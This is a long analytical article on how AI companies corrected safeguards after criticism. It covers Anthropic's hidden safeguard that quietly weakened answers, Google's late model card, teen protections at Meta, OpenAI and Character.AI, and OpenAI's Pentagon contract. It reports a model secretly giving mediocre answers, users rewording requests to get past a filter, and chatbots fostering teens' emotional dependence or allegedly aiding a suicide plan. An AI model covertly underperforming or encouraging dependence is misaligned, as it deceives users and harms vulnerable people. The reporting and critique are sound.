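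Suppose an engineer at a competing lab wants help with a pretraining pipeline. Under a visible safeguard, the engineer sees that Opus 4.8 answered the request, rewords it as an ordinary data-processing task and tries again. The engineer can tell after each attempt whether the new wording got past the filter. To stop this, Anthropic has to block a wide range of similar requests, including many from people who have nothing to do with frontier models. Under a hidden safeguard, the engineer gets a plausible but mediocre answer and doesn't know whether rewording would help.

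This advantage might have spared most users some inconvenience, but it is weaker against the people Anthropic most wanted to stop. A well-funded lab that has read page 13 can give Fable 5 many tasks whose best solutions the lab already knows and check whether the answers are unusually poor. A graduate student with one project and a small budget can't do that, so secrecy might have misled honest users more than determined competitors.

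Hiding the safeguard also removed a way to correct it, because users can report a false positive only if they know it happened. Anthropic's claim of very few false positives was therefore based on its own measurements, whereas anyone could post a screenshot of the protein question.

Anthropic had an alternative to secrecy. It made its cybersecurity and biology filters visible, even though attackers have at least as much reason to probe them and the potential harm is more immediate. Lambert asked why the company had not used a classifier for AI research as well. Anthropic's answer was essentially that a robust visible filter would have taken longer to build.

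### The reversal and what remained

The reaction began almost at once. A reader quoted the passage in *System Card*, a discussion on the forum Hacker News, within an hour of the document's posting there. Anthropic announced the reversal late on Wednesday, June 10, California time, about a day and a half after the release. "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right," a spokesperson told Goldman.

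| | Original safeguard | After the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged request | Fable 5 gives a weaker answer | Opus 4.8 answers in the apps; the API refuses by default |
| Notice to the user | None | Every time, with a reason in the API |
| Anthropic's forecast of false positives | Very few | More, until the classifiers improve |

Anthropic warned that a visible safeguard is easier to work around, so keeping it robust would "unfortunately mean more false positives." The correction made some harmless requests more likely to fail, but let people see when this happened. Anthropic told users they could report mistakes with a thumbs-down on the switch in its apps or an appeal form for API requests.

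The company revised the system card on June 11 and listed the changes at the front. It replaced the description of the safeguard and deleted a footnote about the alignment of models running the earlier version. It also removed the word "further" from a passage on limits to other developers' use of Claude, because the safeguard no longer differed in kind from the others. Listing the changes is better practice than silently replacing the document. But the revised passage no longer gives the estimate of 0.03 percent or names the three methods, so readers have to find these details in critics' quotations.

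The revised card also shows that Anthropic considered the hidden design before launch. Early prototypes made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly, and staff monitored this as possible distress. They also interviewed Claude models about the safeguard. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 expressed various concerns and that the company resolved the central ones before release. A few interviews with outside AI researchers would probably have revealed their reaction to secret interference.

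Anthropic accepted this risk when it chose to hide the safeguard. It documented that it was doing so and later described the decision as a tradeoff, but it misjudged how much users would mind. In an interview before the release, Dianne Na Penn, who leads product management for research, warned the public that the filters would block some harmless requests, but she did not address the research restriction.

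Anthropic continued to restrict requests for help with frontier development and added a national security argument. It told Quiroz-Gutierrez that it did not want Claude to help U.S. adversaries optimize their chips. Foreign chipmakers may have concerned Anthropic from the start, since the original passage mentioned chip design, but the reason it gave there was the pace and safety of AI development.

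Critics were only partly satisfied. Lambert praised the quick change but said it did not fully restore trust. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the end of the secrecy but said it would be much better to drop this category of refusals entirely.

### Whether the change lasted

Outsiders had little time to test the new version. On June 12 Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a US government export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. By early August, Fable 5 was in use again.

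Anthropic then improved the visible safeguards. On August 7 it reported that a retrained classifier had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent in its own tests. Fable 5 would now usually answer everyday questions about symptoms or lab results, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to an Opus model. Fable 5.1 came out on September 1, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filter produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch.

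It is less clear what happened to the safeguard that caused the dispute. The summary and introduction of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describe restrictions in high-risk areas "such as biology and cybersecurity" but don't mention frontier development or hidden interventions. Anthropic may have dropped the restriction or kept it as one of several visible filters. Nothing in those pages suggests that Anthropic has gone back to hiding interventions, but users would have trouble detecting it if it had, so they depend on Anthropic's promise to show the switch every time.

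### Disclosed but not noticed

Anthropic had disclosed the policy, yet almost everyone was surprised, partly because of where the disclosure appeared. It was on page 13, near the front of the card, under the heading "Novel safeguards," where anyone who opened the document could find it. But far more people read the launch announcement. According to the passages that Interconnects quotes, the announcement listed the classifiers for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation but not this safeguard.

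To interpret a result, a researcher needs a notice at the time of use if the company has weakened that particular answer. A system card can only disclose that the company sometimes weakens its answers, so more prominent wording would not have solved the main problem.

Anthropic's disclosure of the safeguard let critics force a correction before most customers had used the model for long. Another company might wrongly conclude that silence is safer, since critics might not have discovered the safeguard for months if Anthropic had never mentioned it. But an employee or a careful tester could still have exposed it later, and Anthropic would then have had to explain both the interference and the concealment.

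The backlash also differed from those over Sora 2 and Grok, where critics wanted the companies to restrict their products more. Here critics objected to the safeguard itself, and Anthropic could end most of the anger by changing how it worked without giving up the restriction. Anthropic also had an alternative ready, since it already used visible fallbacks for other topics. Biology users, who wanted a more accurate filter, had to wait two months because Anthropic had to rewrite the classifier's rules and retrain it.

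### Gemini 2.5 Pro's late report

Anthropic published its card on the day of the release, but Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, without a model card. Google called the model its most intelligent and within days let everyone use it for free in the Gemini app.

Google explained the delay by calling the release experimental. Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product team, told TechCrunch that the company had tested the model for safety and would publish a model card when the model became generally available. This explanation is partly reasonable, because developers keep changing an experimental model and a report on it can quickly become outdated. But anyone with an account could use the experimental version, and a dangerous capability would have been just as dangerous in it as in a general release.

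Critics measured the delay against two promises. In July 2023, Google and other companies told the White House they would publish reports on all significant new models, including their safety evaluations. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, Google agreed to assess the risks of its frontier models before deployment and to be open about how it did so. Neither promise set a deadline for publishing, so Google could say it had kept both once the report appeared. But a safety report is most useful when people are deciding whether to adopt a model, and many had already adopted this one by the time its report came out.

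| Date (2025) | Google's release or report |
|---|---|
| March 25 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, as an experimental version without a model card |
| April 16 | A six-page model card |
| Late April | A longer card, with results on dangerous capabilities |
| June 17 | General availability and a full technical report |

The first card, published 22 days after the release, did not end the criticism. Peter Wildeford, a policy researcher, called it sparse and said outsiders could not use it to check whether Google was keeping its commitments. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology saw it as part of a race to the bottom on safety and transparency. The card did not mention Google's safety framework.

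The longer card fixed much of this within two weeks, perhaps because of the criticism, although Google had always said more documentation would follow. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. The company replied that it was fulfilling them.

### Timing at Google and its competitors since then

Late or missing reports were common in 2025. OpenAI released its research agent, deep research, about three weeks before publishing the system card. In April it released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published its model card six weeks later. Each company decided for itself which releases were important enough to need a report and when the report was due.

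Timing improved later that year. OpenAI published cards with GPT-5 in August and GPT-5.1 in November, and Google published one with Gemini 3 Pro, also in November. The clearest examples from 2026 are Anthropic's cards for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, which carry the same dates as the releases. California's SB 53 now requires frontier developers to publish a report no later than a new model's release. Google's timely card for Gemini 3 Pro is encouraging, but the company's delay in 2025 arose from labeling a model experimental, so a better test is whether it also documents early versions on time.

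Anthropic published Fable 5's card on time but corrected it on June 25, more than two weeks after the model's release. The correction changed the summary's rating of alignment risk, the danger that the model itself acts harmfully, from "low" to "very low." The detailed assessment had said "very low" all along, so people who read only the summary had seen a higher risk rating than the one Anthropic had reached.

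## Protections for minors added after press reports and lawsuits

Anthropic made its hidden safeguard visible within two days, and the people affected lost little besides time. Other companies took months or years to protect minors from their chatbots, and by then families had sued over the deaths of teenagers. Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI (where users talk to invented personas) all let teenagers use their chatbots and added most of the protections only after journalists or plaintiffs had described the harm in public.

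### What Meta's reviewers approved

In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards," that defined which behavior staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the document, which was more than 200 pages long, according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*.

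The standards permitted a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual." In one example labeled acceptable, the bot admired the body of a shirtless eight-year-old. The bot could not, however, describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Other passages let it argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people, or write false stories about living people if it added a disclaimer.

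Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It had removed the passages about flirting and romantic roleplay with children after Reuters sent questions but before the story appeared. Its spokesman Andy Stone called the passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies." He said those policies already prohibited such content but acknowledged that the company had enforced them inconsistently. Meta had not revised the other passages Reuters asked about, and it declined to share the new version, so outsiders could not check the correction.

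The passages were probably not accidental. They included examples and an age limit, so someone had thought about where to draw the line. The senior staff who signed off could easily have missed the examples in a 200-page document, but in that case their approval meant little. The document stated that it did not necessarily describe "ideal or even preferable" answers, but it did set the limit of what a bot could say, and the reviewers were plainly wrong to approve that limit.

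### Warnings inside Meta

The guidelines showed what Meta had approved but not whether anyone had objected. That became public in January 2026 through a lawsuit in which New Mexico's attorney general accused Meta of failing to protect children on Facebook and Instagram. The state had obtained internal emails and messages about the chatbots, which Meta launched in early 2024. *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (DZRH News, 2026), a copy of a Reuters report, describes the emails and messages in detail.

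In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that letting adults create romantic companion characters who were under 18 was not "advisable or defensible." Antigone Davis, Meta's global head of safety, agreed that such characters sexualized minors. Nick Clegg, who ran global policy until early 2025, worried that teenagers might use the companions mostly for sexual conversations and predicted an "inevitable societal backlash."

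Mark Zuckerberg's role is less clear than some headlines suggest. In February 2024, an employee relayed that he wanted to block explicit conversations with at least younger teens and to stop adults from using underage characters for romance. Stone cited these instructions in Meta's defense and accused the state of cherry-picking. But according to notes from a meeting that month, Zuckerberg wanted the rules to be "less restrictive than proposed." In March, an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls that could turn the chatbots off, but that the leaders of the generative AI group had refused, citing Zuckerberg's decision. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* also separates his position on explicit conversations from his position on parental controls.

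None of the messages the state cited came from Zuckerberg, so the evidence about him is secondhand. The evidence about the company is much stronger. Safety staff asked for parental controls, and Meta went without them for more than a year and a half. Whoever made the decision, the company overruled a warning from its own staff.

Outsiders had warned Meta too. Senator Markey wrote to the company in 2023 about the danger chatbots posed to minors, and complained two years later that it had ignored him. In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal found that Meta's chatbots engaged in sexual roleplay with users of all ages. The next month 28 state attorneys general sent Meta a letter and gave it until June 10 to respond, according to the Alaska Department of Law. The offending passages were still in the guidelines when Reuters asked about them in August.

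Meta then tightened its rules in three steps. At the end of August it said that, as an interim measure, it was retraining its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide or disordered eating, or have romantic conversations, with teenagers. It also limited teenagers to a smaller set of AI characters. In October it announced that parents would be able to block particular characters or turn off private chats with all of them, which was close to what its staff had requested in early 2024. In January 2026 it removed teenagers' access to all the characters until it had built a new version.

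Removing the characters solved only part of the problem, because teenagers could still use Meta's general assistant. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates technology for families, had found that Meta AI regularly missed clear signs of self-harm, and the nonprofit's chief executive called it unsuitable for anyone under 18.

### OpenAI and the Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI on August 26, alleging that ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in them and had helped him plan his death. He had been using GPT-4o, the model that OpenAI had partly rolled back that spring to reduce its flattery. The complaint quotes extensively from his conversations and alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content.

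OpenAI acknowledged the same day that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could weaken in long ones. In court that November, it denied responsibility, saying that Adam had violated its terms by getting around its protections and that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. If so, repeated referrals did not keep him safe, and a safeguard that involves another person might have helped more.

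Three weeks before the Raines sued OpenAI, the Center for Countering Digital Hate reported that ChatGPT gave dangerous responses more than half the time to researchers posing as vulnerable teenagers. At that point Common Sense Media still rated ChatGPT a "moderate risk" for teens, with enough guardrails to make it relatively safer than companion chatbots, according to an Associated Press story carried by the radio station KPUG. OpenAI announced its parental controls a week after the suit and released them before the end of September.

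It has since added protections in several steps.

| Date | Step | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Parental controls | Parents who link their account to a teenager's can set quiet hours, change some settings and receive alerts in certain high-risk situations |
| December 2025 | Under-18 rules in the Model Spec | How the models should behave with teenagers |
| January 2026 | Age prediction | Accounts that appear to belong to minors move to an under-18 experience |
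| August 2026 | ChatGPT for Teens | Study tools, break reminders, alerts about eating disorders and stricter rules against romantic or emotional language |
| October 2026 | Limits on weapons information | Practical details about weapons and security systems, even when a teenager's question looks harmless |

Critics objected at each stage. When OpenAI announced its plans in September 2025, Josh Golin of the children's advocacy group Fairplay (2025) said that calling something a teen version "does not make it safe for teens." The next month, Common Sense Media (2025) credited ChatGPT with better guardrails but rated it "High Risk" and advised teenagers not to use it for mental health advice. *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT* (Curry, 2025) reported that the company was still under pressure in December, when it added the under-18 rules.

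OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on August 18, 2026, combining the earlier steps with new ones. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), it applies automatically to users who give their age as 13 to 17 or whom OpenAI's system estimates to be under 18. It runs on the ordinary ChatGPT with different settings, instructions and filters. Child safety experts interviewed for Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* agreed that the product needed extensive independent testing before they could recommend it.

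### How Common Sense Media tested the teen version

Common Sense Media was already testing ChatGPT on teen accounts when OpenAI announced the new version, so it could run the same prompts before and after the launch. It ran more than 4,000 in all between July 13 and September 28. Psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of its 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a referral to a professional. Common Sense Media published the results on October 7 in *ChatGPT for Teens*, which rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

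Some protections worked. ChatGPT refused every request for explicit sexual or romantic roleplay and generally gave no instructions for self-harm or disordered eating. The clinical reviewers considered much of its crisis advice sound. The tests differ too much from those of August 2025 for a direct comparison, but dangerous advice seems to have become less of a problem. The low rating came mainly from five other failures.

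The most worrying failure was in parental alerts. Testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account and wrote as invented teenagers who spoke openly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. No parent received an alert, even though some conversations lasted an hour. In the longer rounds of testing, an account used before the launch produced two alerts, three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. Another account produced two alerts after the launch, each within an hour. Common Sense Media concluded that alerts depend more on an account's history than on the seriousness of what a teenager writes.

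OpenAI gave a simpler explanation. It said that alerts start working only about three hours after a parent and a teenager link their accounts, and that the testers had mostly finished before then. This fits much of the evidence, because the accounts that did produce alerts had been in use for longer. One of those alerts came on August 28, three days into the second round, so the system may not need weeks of history, unless that account was older. Common Sense Media replied that some of its new accounts had been linked for more than three hours, but did not say how many. Linking a new account, waiting a day and repeating the test would largely settle the matter. OpenAI mentioned the three-hour delay on its help page only after reviewing a draft of the report, so parents had no better way of knowing about it than the testers did.

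The second failure concerned crisis referrals. ChatGPT offered no crisis resource in more than a quarter of the cases where the psychiatrists wanted one.

| Response to the 201 prompts | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Names a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Refers to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Offers any crisis resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encourages talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

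The drop from 77 to 74 percent is about six prompts and could easily be chance. The drop in hotline referrals is about 20 prompts and less likely to be chance. The share of responses naming a hotline fell from 88 to 77 percent on suicide and self-harm prompts, though it rose from 4 to 58 percent on substance use. The new teen settings may not be the cause because, as Common Sense Media acknowledges, OpenAI could have changed the underlying model between the two rounds.

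According to *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026), OpenAI answered that its own, larger data showed an increase in hotline information displayed to users under 18 during the period. That doesn't contradict the test, because the total can rise if more teenagers are in distress or if ChatGPT displays hotlines where nobody needs them. The testers saw signs of the latter when ChatGPT offered a crisis resource in response to 27 of 30 questions about ADHD, none of which called for one. To rebut the test, OpenAI would need to publish the share of serious disclosures that received a referral, which is harder to measure because somebody has to decide which disclosures were serious.

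The third failure was that ChatGPT still talked like a friend. Under OpenAI's new rules, it should not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Common Sense Media ran 168 prompts on the accounts of a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old and found most answers practically unchanged since before the launch. ChatGPT said its favorite color was deep blue, which is fairly harmless. A more serious case came when a tester wrote that friends were worried about how much time the teenager spent with ChatGPT, and it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." The rule against encouraging emotional dependence is meant for situations like this. OpenAI did not dispute the finding in the objections Fried lists.

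Study mode, which is supposed to guide students through homework, also failed the test. It often offered a button labeled "Show me the answer." Parents can schedule hours when new chats begin in this mode, but a teenager could leave it by deleting one word from the message box, and ChatGPT then completed every assignment. OpenAI told Fried that it had deliberately made leaving easy after consulting teenagers and education experts. Its announcement had said only that Study mode would be on "by default" during those hours, but a parent could still reasonably have expected a parental control to be harder to turn off.

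Finally, the testers could not get the age prediction to work. Over seven days, they used accounts registered to 19-year-olds to send about 1,000 prompts, including mentions of middle school, locker combinations and summer camp. ChatGPT acknowledged that the user was 13 but never switched the account to the teen version. OpenAI said the system relies on several signals and can take two weeks, during which it applies some weaker protections. By that standard, the test was too short. But a 13-year-old can have many conversations in two weeks, and a user's statement that they are 13 is already fairly good evidence of their age.

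Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI, the company it criticized, and from other technology companies, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). It also campaigned with OpenAI for a California measure that would require parental alerts and independent audits of child safety. These ties more likely made its verdict milder than harsher. A better reason for caution is that the group did not measure how often its graders agreed.

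Its largest concern was that parents would trust the new protections too much. News coverage could have that effect even if OpenAI exaggerated nothing. The Associated Press headlined its launch story *Meet OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn't talk about sex or suicide* (Ortutay, 2026), but the testers held hundreds of exchanges with the chatbot about one of those subjects. Some promised features were also late. Alerts about eating disorders began on September 10, more than three weeks after the announcement.

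### New limits on weapons information

On October 30, three weeks after the report, OpenAI announced more restrictions, this time aimed at violence. According to *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026), ChatGPT would stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons and security systems, even if they showed no sign of violent intent. For users of every age, it would give less detail about past mass attacks and would not reconstruct how an attacker carried one out. It would also be able to end a chat in which someone seemed fixated on violence, and OpenAI might suspend the account after several such chats.

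These limits will block some legitimate questions, such as those from a student writing about a massacre, and OpenAI said the rules on past attacks apply whatever the user's reason for asking. The company appears to have accepted this tradeoff. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reported that OpenAI had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter and that AI companies faced growing scrutiny of how they detect threats.

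The announcement addressed one of Common Sense Media's five complaints. OpenAI said it had strengthened its age prediction, which now keeps checking for new signals and moves users to the teen version when those signals warrant it. It also said it was working on alerts that tell parents when it suspends a teenager's account for repeatedly discussing violence. It promised a first Community Safety Report on violence prevention in early 2027. Another test would be needed to show whether alerts about suicide now work on new accounts.

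### Character.AI

Character.AI's main product was the kind of conversation that Meta's staff had worried about. Its users could talk for hours with chatbots that played friends, celebrities or romantic partners. In October 2024, Megan Garcia of Florida sued the company over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She alleged that a chatbot had drawn him into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship that led to his suicide.

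Character.AI announced new safeguards on the day she sued. They included a message directing users to a crisis hotline, a notice after an hour of use and changes to reduce sensitive content for minors. That December more families sued, in Texas, and the company announced a separate, more conservative model for teenagers. In March 2025 it began offering parents a weekly summary of their child's time on the app and the characters the child used most, but not the conversations.

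All of these safeguards left the main product in place. Common Sense Media tested Character.AI and similar apps with experts from Stanford's medical school and concluded in *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) that nobody under 18 should use them. In May a federal judge allowed most of Garcia's case to proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. More families sued in September, and the Federal Trade Commission asked Character.AI and six other companies how they protected children.

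On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by November 25. Until then it limited them to two hours a day, and it later offered them structured stories instead. The change removed a central feature for some of the company's most devoted users. It went further than OpenAI, which still lets teenagers talk to ChatGPT about almost anything, and came about three months before Meta acted. Because the restriction depends on knowing who is under 18, Character.AI also introduced age checks. OpenAI's experience suggests that these checks should be tested independently.

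### Warnings, lawsuits and corrections compared

The dates below show how long each company took to add protections. The earliest warning is the first well-documented one about minors, but someone may have raised the problem earlier.

| | Meta | OpenAI | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest warning | 2023, letter from Markey | August 6, 2025, tests with teen personas | October 2024, the first lawsuit |
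| First relevant lawsuit | December 2023, New Mexico's case about its platforms | August 26, 2025, the Raine case | October 2024, the Garcia case |
| First correction | August 2025 | September 2025 | October 2024 |
| Broadest correction so far | January 2026, no AI characters for teens | August 2026, ChatGPT for Teens | November 2025, no open-ended chat for teens |

OpenAI made its first correction within five weeks of being sued, and Character.AI made its first in less than a day. These corrections were narrow. Character.AI took 13 months to make its broadest correction, and OpenAI took almost 12. Meta took two years to make its broadest, counting from its own staff's warnings in early 2024. Teenagers' conversations with chatbots happen in private, and the people most likely to see the effects are parents who don't know about the conversations, whereas anyone could reproduce GPT-4o's flattery.

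### What the lawsuits added

Press criticism produced some quick results. Just by asking questions, Reuters got Meta to delete the worst passages from guidelines that Meta had never meant to publish. Journalists could not compel Meta to show who had objected or what it had rejected, but New Mexico could, and its filing contained evidence that managers had refused a specific safeguard. The Raine complaint likewise made public months of conversations that no outside tester could have seen.

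According to Briefly's *Meta balked at turning over AI chatbot records in lawsuit*, New Mexico accused Meta of refusing to fully produce its chatbot records, while Meta argued that they were irrelevant and beyond the scope of an earlier court order. The state's lawyers selected the messages that emerged, so a full set might make Meta look better or worse.

In March 2026 a jury in Santa Fe found Meta liable for 75,000 violations of New Mexico's consumer protection law and ordered it to pay $375 million, as Fortune (2026) reported. That is the maximum of $5,000 per violation. The case was mainly about Facebook and Instagram, so the verdict was not a judgment on Meta's chatbots. Still, Meta removed its AI characters for teenagers the week before the internal messages became public and shortly before the trial. The timing suggests that the case influenced the decision, though Congress, parents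 and the press were also putting pressure on Meta.

Lawsuits are a poor way to discover dangers, because somebody usually has to be harmed before there is a case. They can also end before the public learns much. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had hired Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. Settling spared the families a trial, but it also meant no jury would examine what Character.AI's staff had known.

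A verdict or settlement binds only the companies involved, so some of the people who won in court have asked for legislation, which can also apply to a company before a family has reason to sue it. The New Mexico Department of Justice urged the state's lawmakers to require age verification by law instead of relying on a court order. California had already passed a chatbot law by November 2025, according to Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025). It requires chatbot operators to have procedures for conversations about suicide and self-harm, and to remind minors every three hours to take a break and that they are not talking to a human. Some senators had also proposed banning AI companions for minors nationwide.

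## Contracts and policies rewritten after criticism, and those left standing

Common Sense Media could check ChatGPT's protections for minors by opening teen accounts and typing. A contract is harder to check, because outsiders often see only the sentences a company chooses to publish and may never learn whether the other party obeys them. In March 2026 OpenAI amended a contract with the US Department of Defense three days after announcing it, because critics feared it would allow surveillance of Americans. (The Trump administration prefers the name Department of War, which OpenAI also uses.)

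### How the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop military prototypes. Anthropic was the first leading AI developer on the government's classified networks. It insisted that the military not use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which can decide to strike a target without direct human oversight.

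*Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) traces the dispute to a memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued in January 2026. Hegseth gave the department 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He also told it to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications."

A company's limits conflict with this policy wherever the law permits something the company would forbid. Data purchases are the main example. Laperruque (2026) explains in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* that military and intelligence agencies increasingly buy large datasets about people from commercial brokers, and that no independent court has ruled on whether this is legal. An AI model could combine these records into profiles of huge numbers of people. Laperruque, a surveillance specialist at the Center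 for Democracy & Technology, thinks these purchases were central to the dispute.

Anthropic kept its limits. On February 27, Hegseth announced he would designate the company a "supply chain risk," a label the government more often gives to firms suspected of ties to hostile states. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology.

### The terms OpenAI announced first

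Hours later, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI had reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. He had publicly backed Anthropic's stand earlier that day, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's two red lines and had a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes three ways of protecting these red lines. OpenAI would run the models only in the cloud, behind a "safety stack" of technical safeguards that it controlled. Some of its security-cleared engineers and safety researchers would stay involved. The contract would also set limits, and OpenAI published a few sentences of it.

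Those sentences allowed the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes." They prohibited the system from controlling autonomous weapons by itself wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control." They also prohibited the Pentagon from using it for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with" several laws and an executive order on intelligence.

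Both limits mostly restate rules that already bound the Pentagon, which probably explains why it accepted red lines that sounded like the ones it had just rejected. Anthropic wanted to forbid certain uses even if they were legal, while OpenAI accepted the law as the limit and relied on its technical controls for further protection. OpenAI argued that this approach made its red lines more enforceable than Anthropic's, and said it had asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms.

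### Three days of protest

The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295 percent from Friday to Saturday, as Lee (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*. One-star reviews rose 775 percent. Claude reached first place in Apple's US App Store that day, up from 124th a month earlier, and on Monday it passed ChatGPT in US downloads for the first time.

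The loss to OpenAI was smaller than these figures suggest. Lee gives the rise in uninstalls only as a percentage, and uninstalls can quadruple from a low base without doing much damage. ChatGPT's daily US users fell 13 percent on Saturday, but part of that may be an ordinary weekend dip, since the number was down only 2 percent from the week before. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times larger than Claude's.

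Google and OpenAI employees also objected, signing an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided" that urged both companies to refuse the Pentagon's demands on surveillance and autonomous killing. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* reported an early count of more than 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google. Fortune (2026) later reported nearly 900 signatures and said that Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, left over the controversy. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI researcher, wrote on X that he did not think "this deal was worth it."

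On Monday, March 2, Altman told employees that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" the announcement. He said the company had been trying to calm the conflict between the Pentagon and the AI industry, "but I think it just looked opportunistic and sloppy." Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he had gone back to Emil Michael, the Pentagon official responsible for research and engineering, to rework the contract. By that night the two sides had agreed on new language but had not signed it.

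OpenAI had reason to expect the problem. Anthropic's insistence on similar guarantees about commercially purchased data was reportedly a major reason its talks failed, according to Nolan (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*. OpenAI may not have known every detail of those talks, but it chose to sign within days, even though this issue had just helped end them. It therefore seems more likely that OpenAI accepted the risk of weak first wording than that it overlooked it.

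### What the new wording changed

OpenAI added two clauses and announced a separate assurance about intelligence agencies.

| Subject | Published February 28 | Added March 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information | "Consistent with applicable laws," the Pentagon may not "intentionally" use the system to spy on Americans at home |
| Purchased data | Not mentioned | The Pentagon "understands" the limit to cover deliberate tracking with "commercially acquired" personal data |
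| Intelligence agencies | Must follow existing law when handling private information | OpenAI says agencies such as the NSA may not use its services without a new agreement |
| Autonomous weapons | No independent use where law or policy requires human control | No change |

The mention of purchased data is the clearest improvement. The first version covered only "private information." According to Axios, that would have left out location records, browsing histories and financial information bought from brokers. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the new surveillance language "a significant improvement" but noted that it did not address autonomous weapons.

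### Whether the new wording binds the Pentagon

Other lawyers doubted that the clauses would prevent much, mainly because of the words "intentionally" and "deliberate." EFF, a digital rights group, called such terms "weasel words." US agencies have long described their collection of Americans' data as incidental to surveilling foreigners. Laperruque gives the example of US Special Operations Command, which bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only 1 percent of those users were American, the military obtained sensitive records on nearly a million Americans, arguably without "intentionally" surveilling any of them.

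The word "surveillance" is also ambiguous. The government has long maintained that the word means collecting data, not searching data an agency already has. If an officer asked OpenAI's model to profile every American in a purchased database who visited a certain website, OpenAI could say the second new clause forbids the request because it mentions the "use" of purchased data. The Pentagon could answer that it already has the data and that searching it is not surveillance, tracking or monitoring. OpenAI has published no definitions that would settle the disagreement.

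Even a clear prohibition would need someone to enforce it. Tillipman, an expert on government contracts at George Washington University, reads the phrase "consistent with applicable laws" as leaving interpretation to the Pentagon. If OpenAI disagrees, the Pentagon acts on its own reading and OpenAI can dispute it afterward, perhaps months or years too late. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract after a violation, but by then the surveillance would have happened. Termination may also be impossible in wartime. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration was ready to use government powers to keep Claude if Anthropic tried to withdraw it from military use.

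OpenAI's technical controls may therefore protect people better than the contract does. A filter can block a forbidden request when someone makes it, and OpenAI says it can update its filters and independently verify that nobody crosses its red lines. But the contract permits all lawful purposes, and Tillipman asks which provision prevails if the technical controls block a lawful request. Hegseth's memo suggests the Pentagon would object to the block. Altman told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions" and hoped the government would tolerate the technical controls because OpenAI's models were the best.

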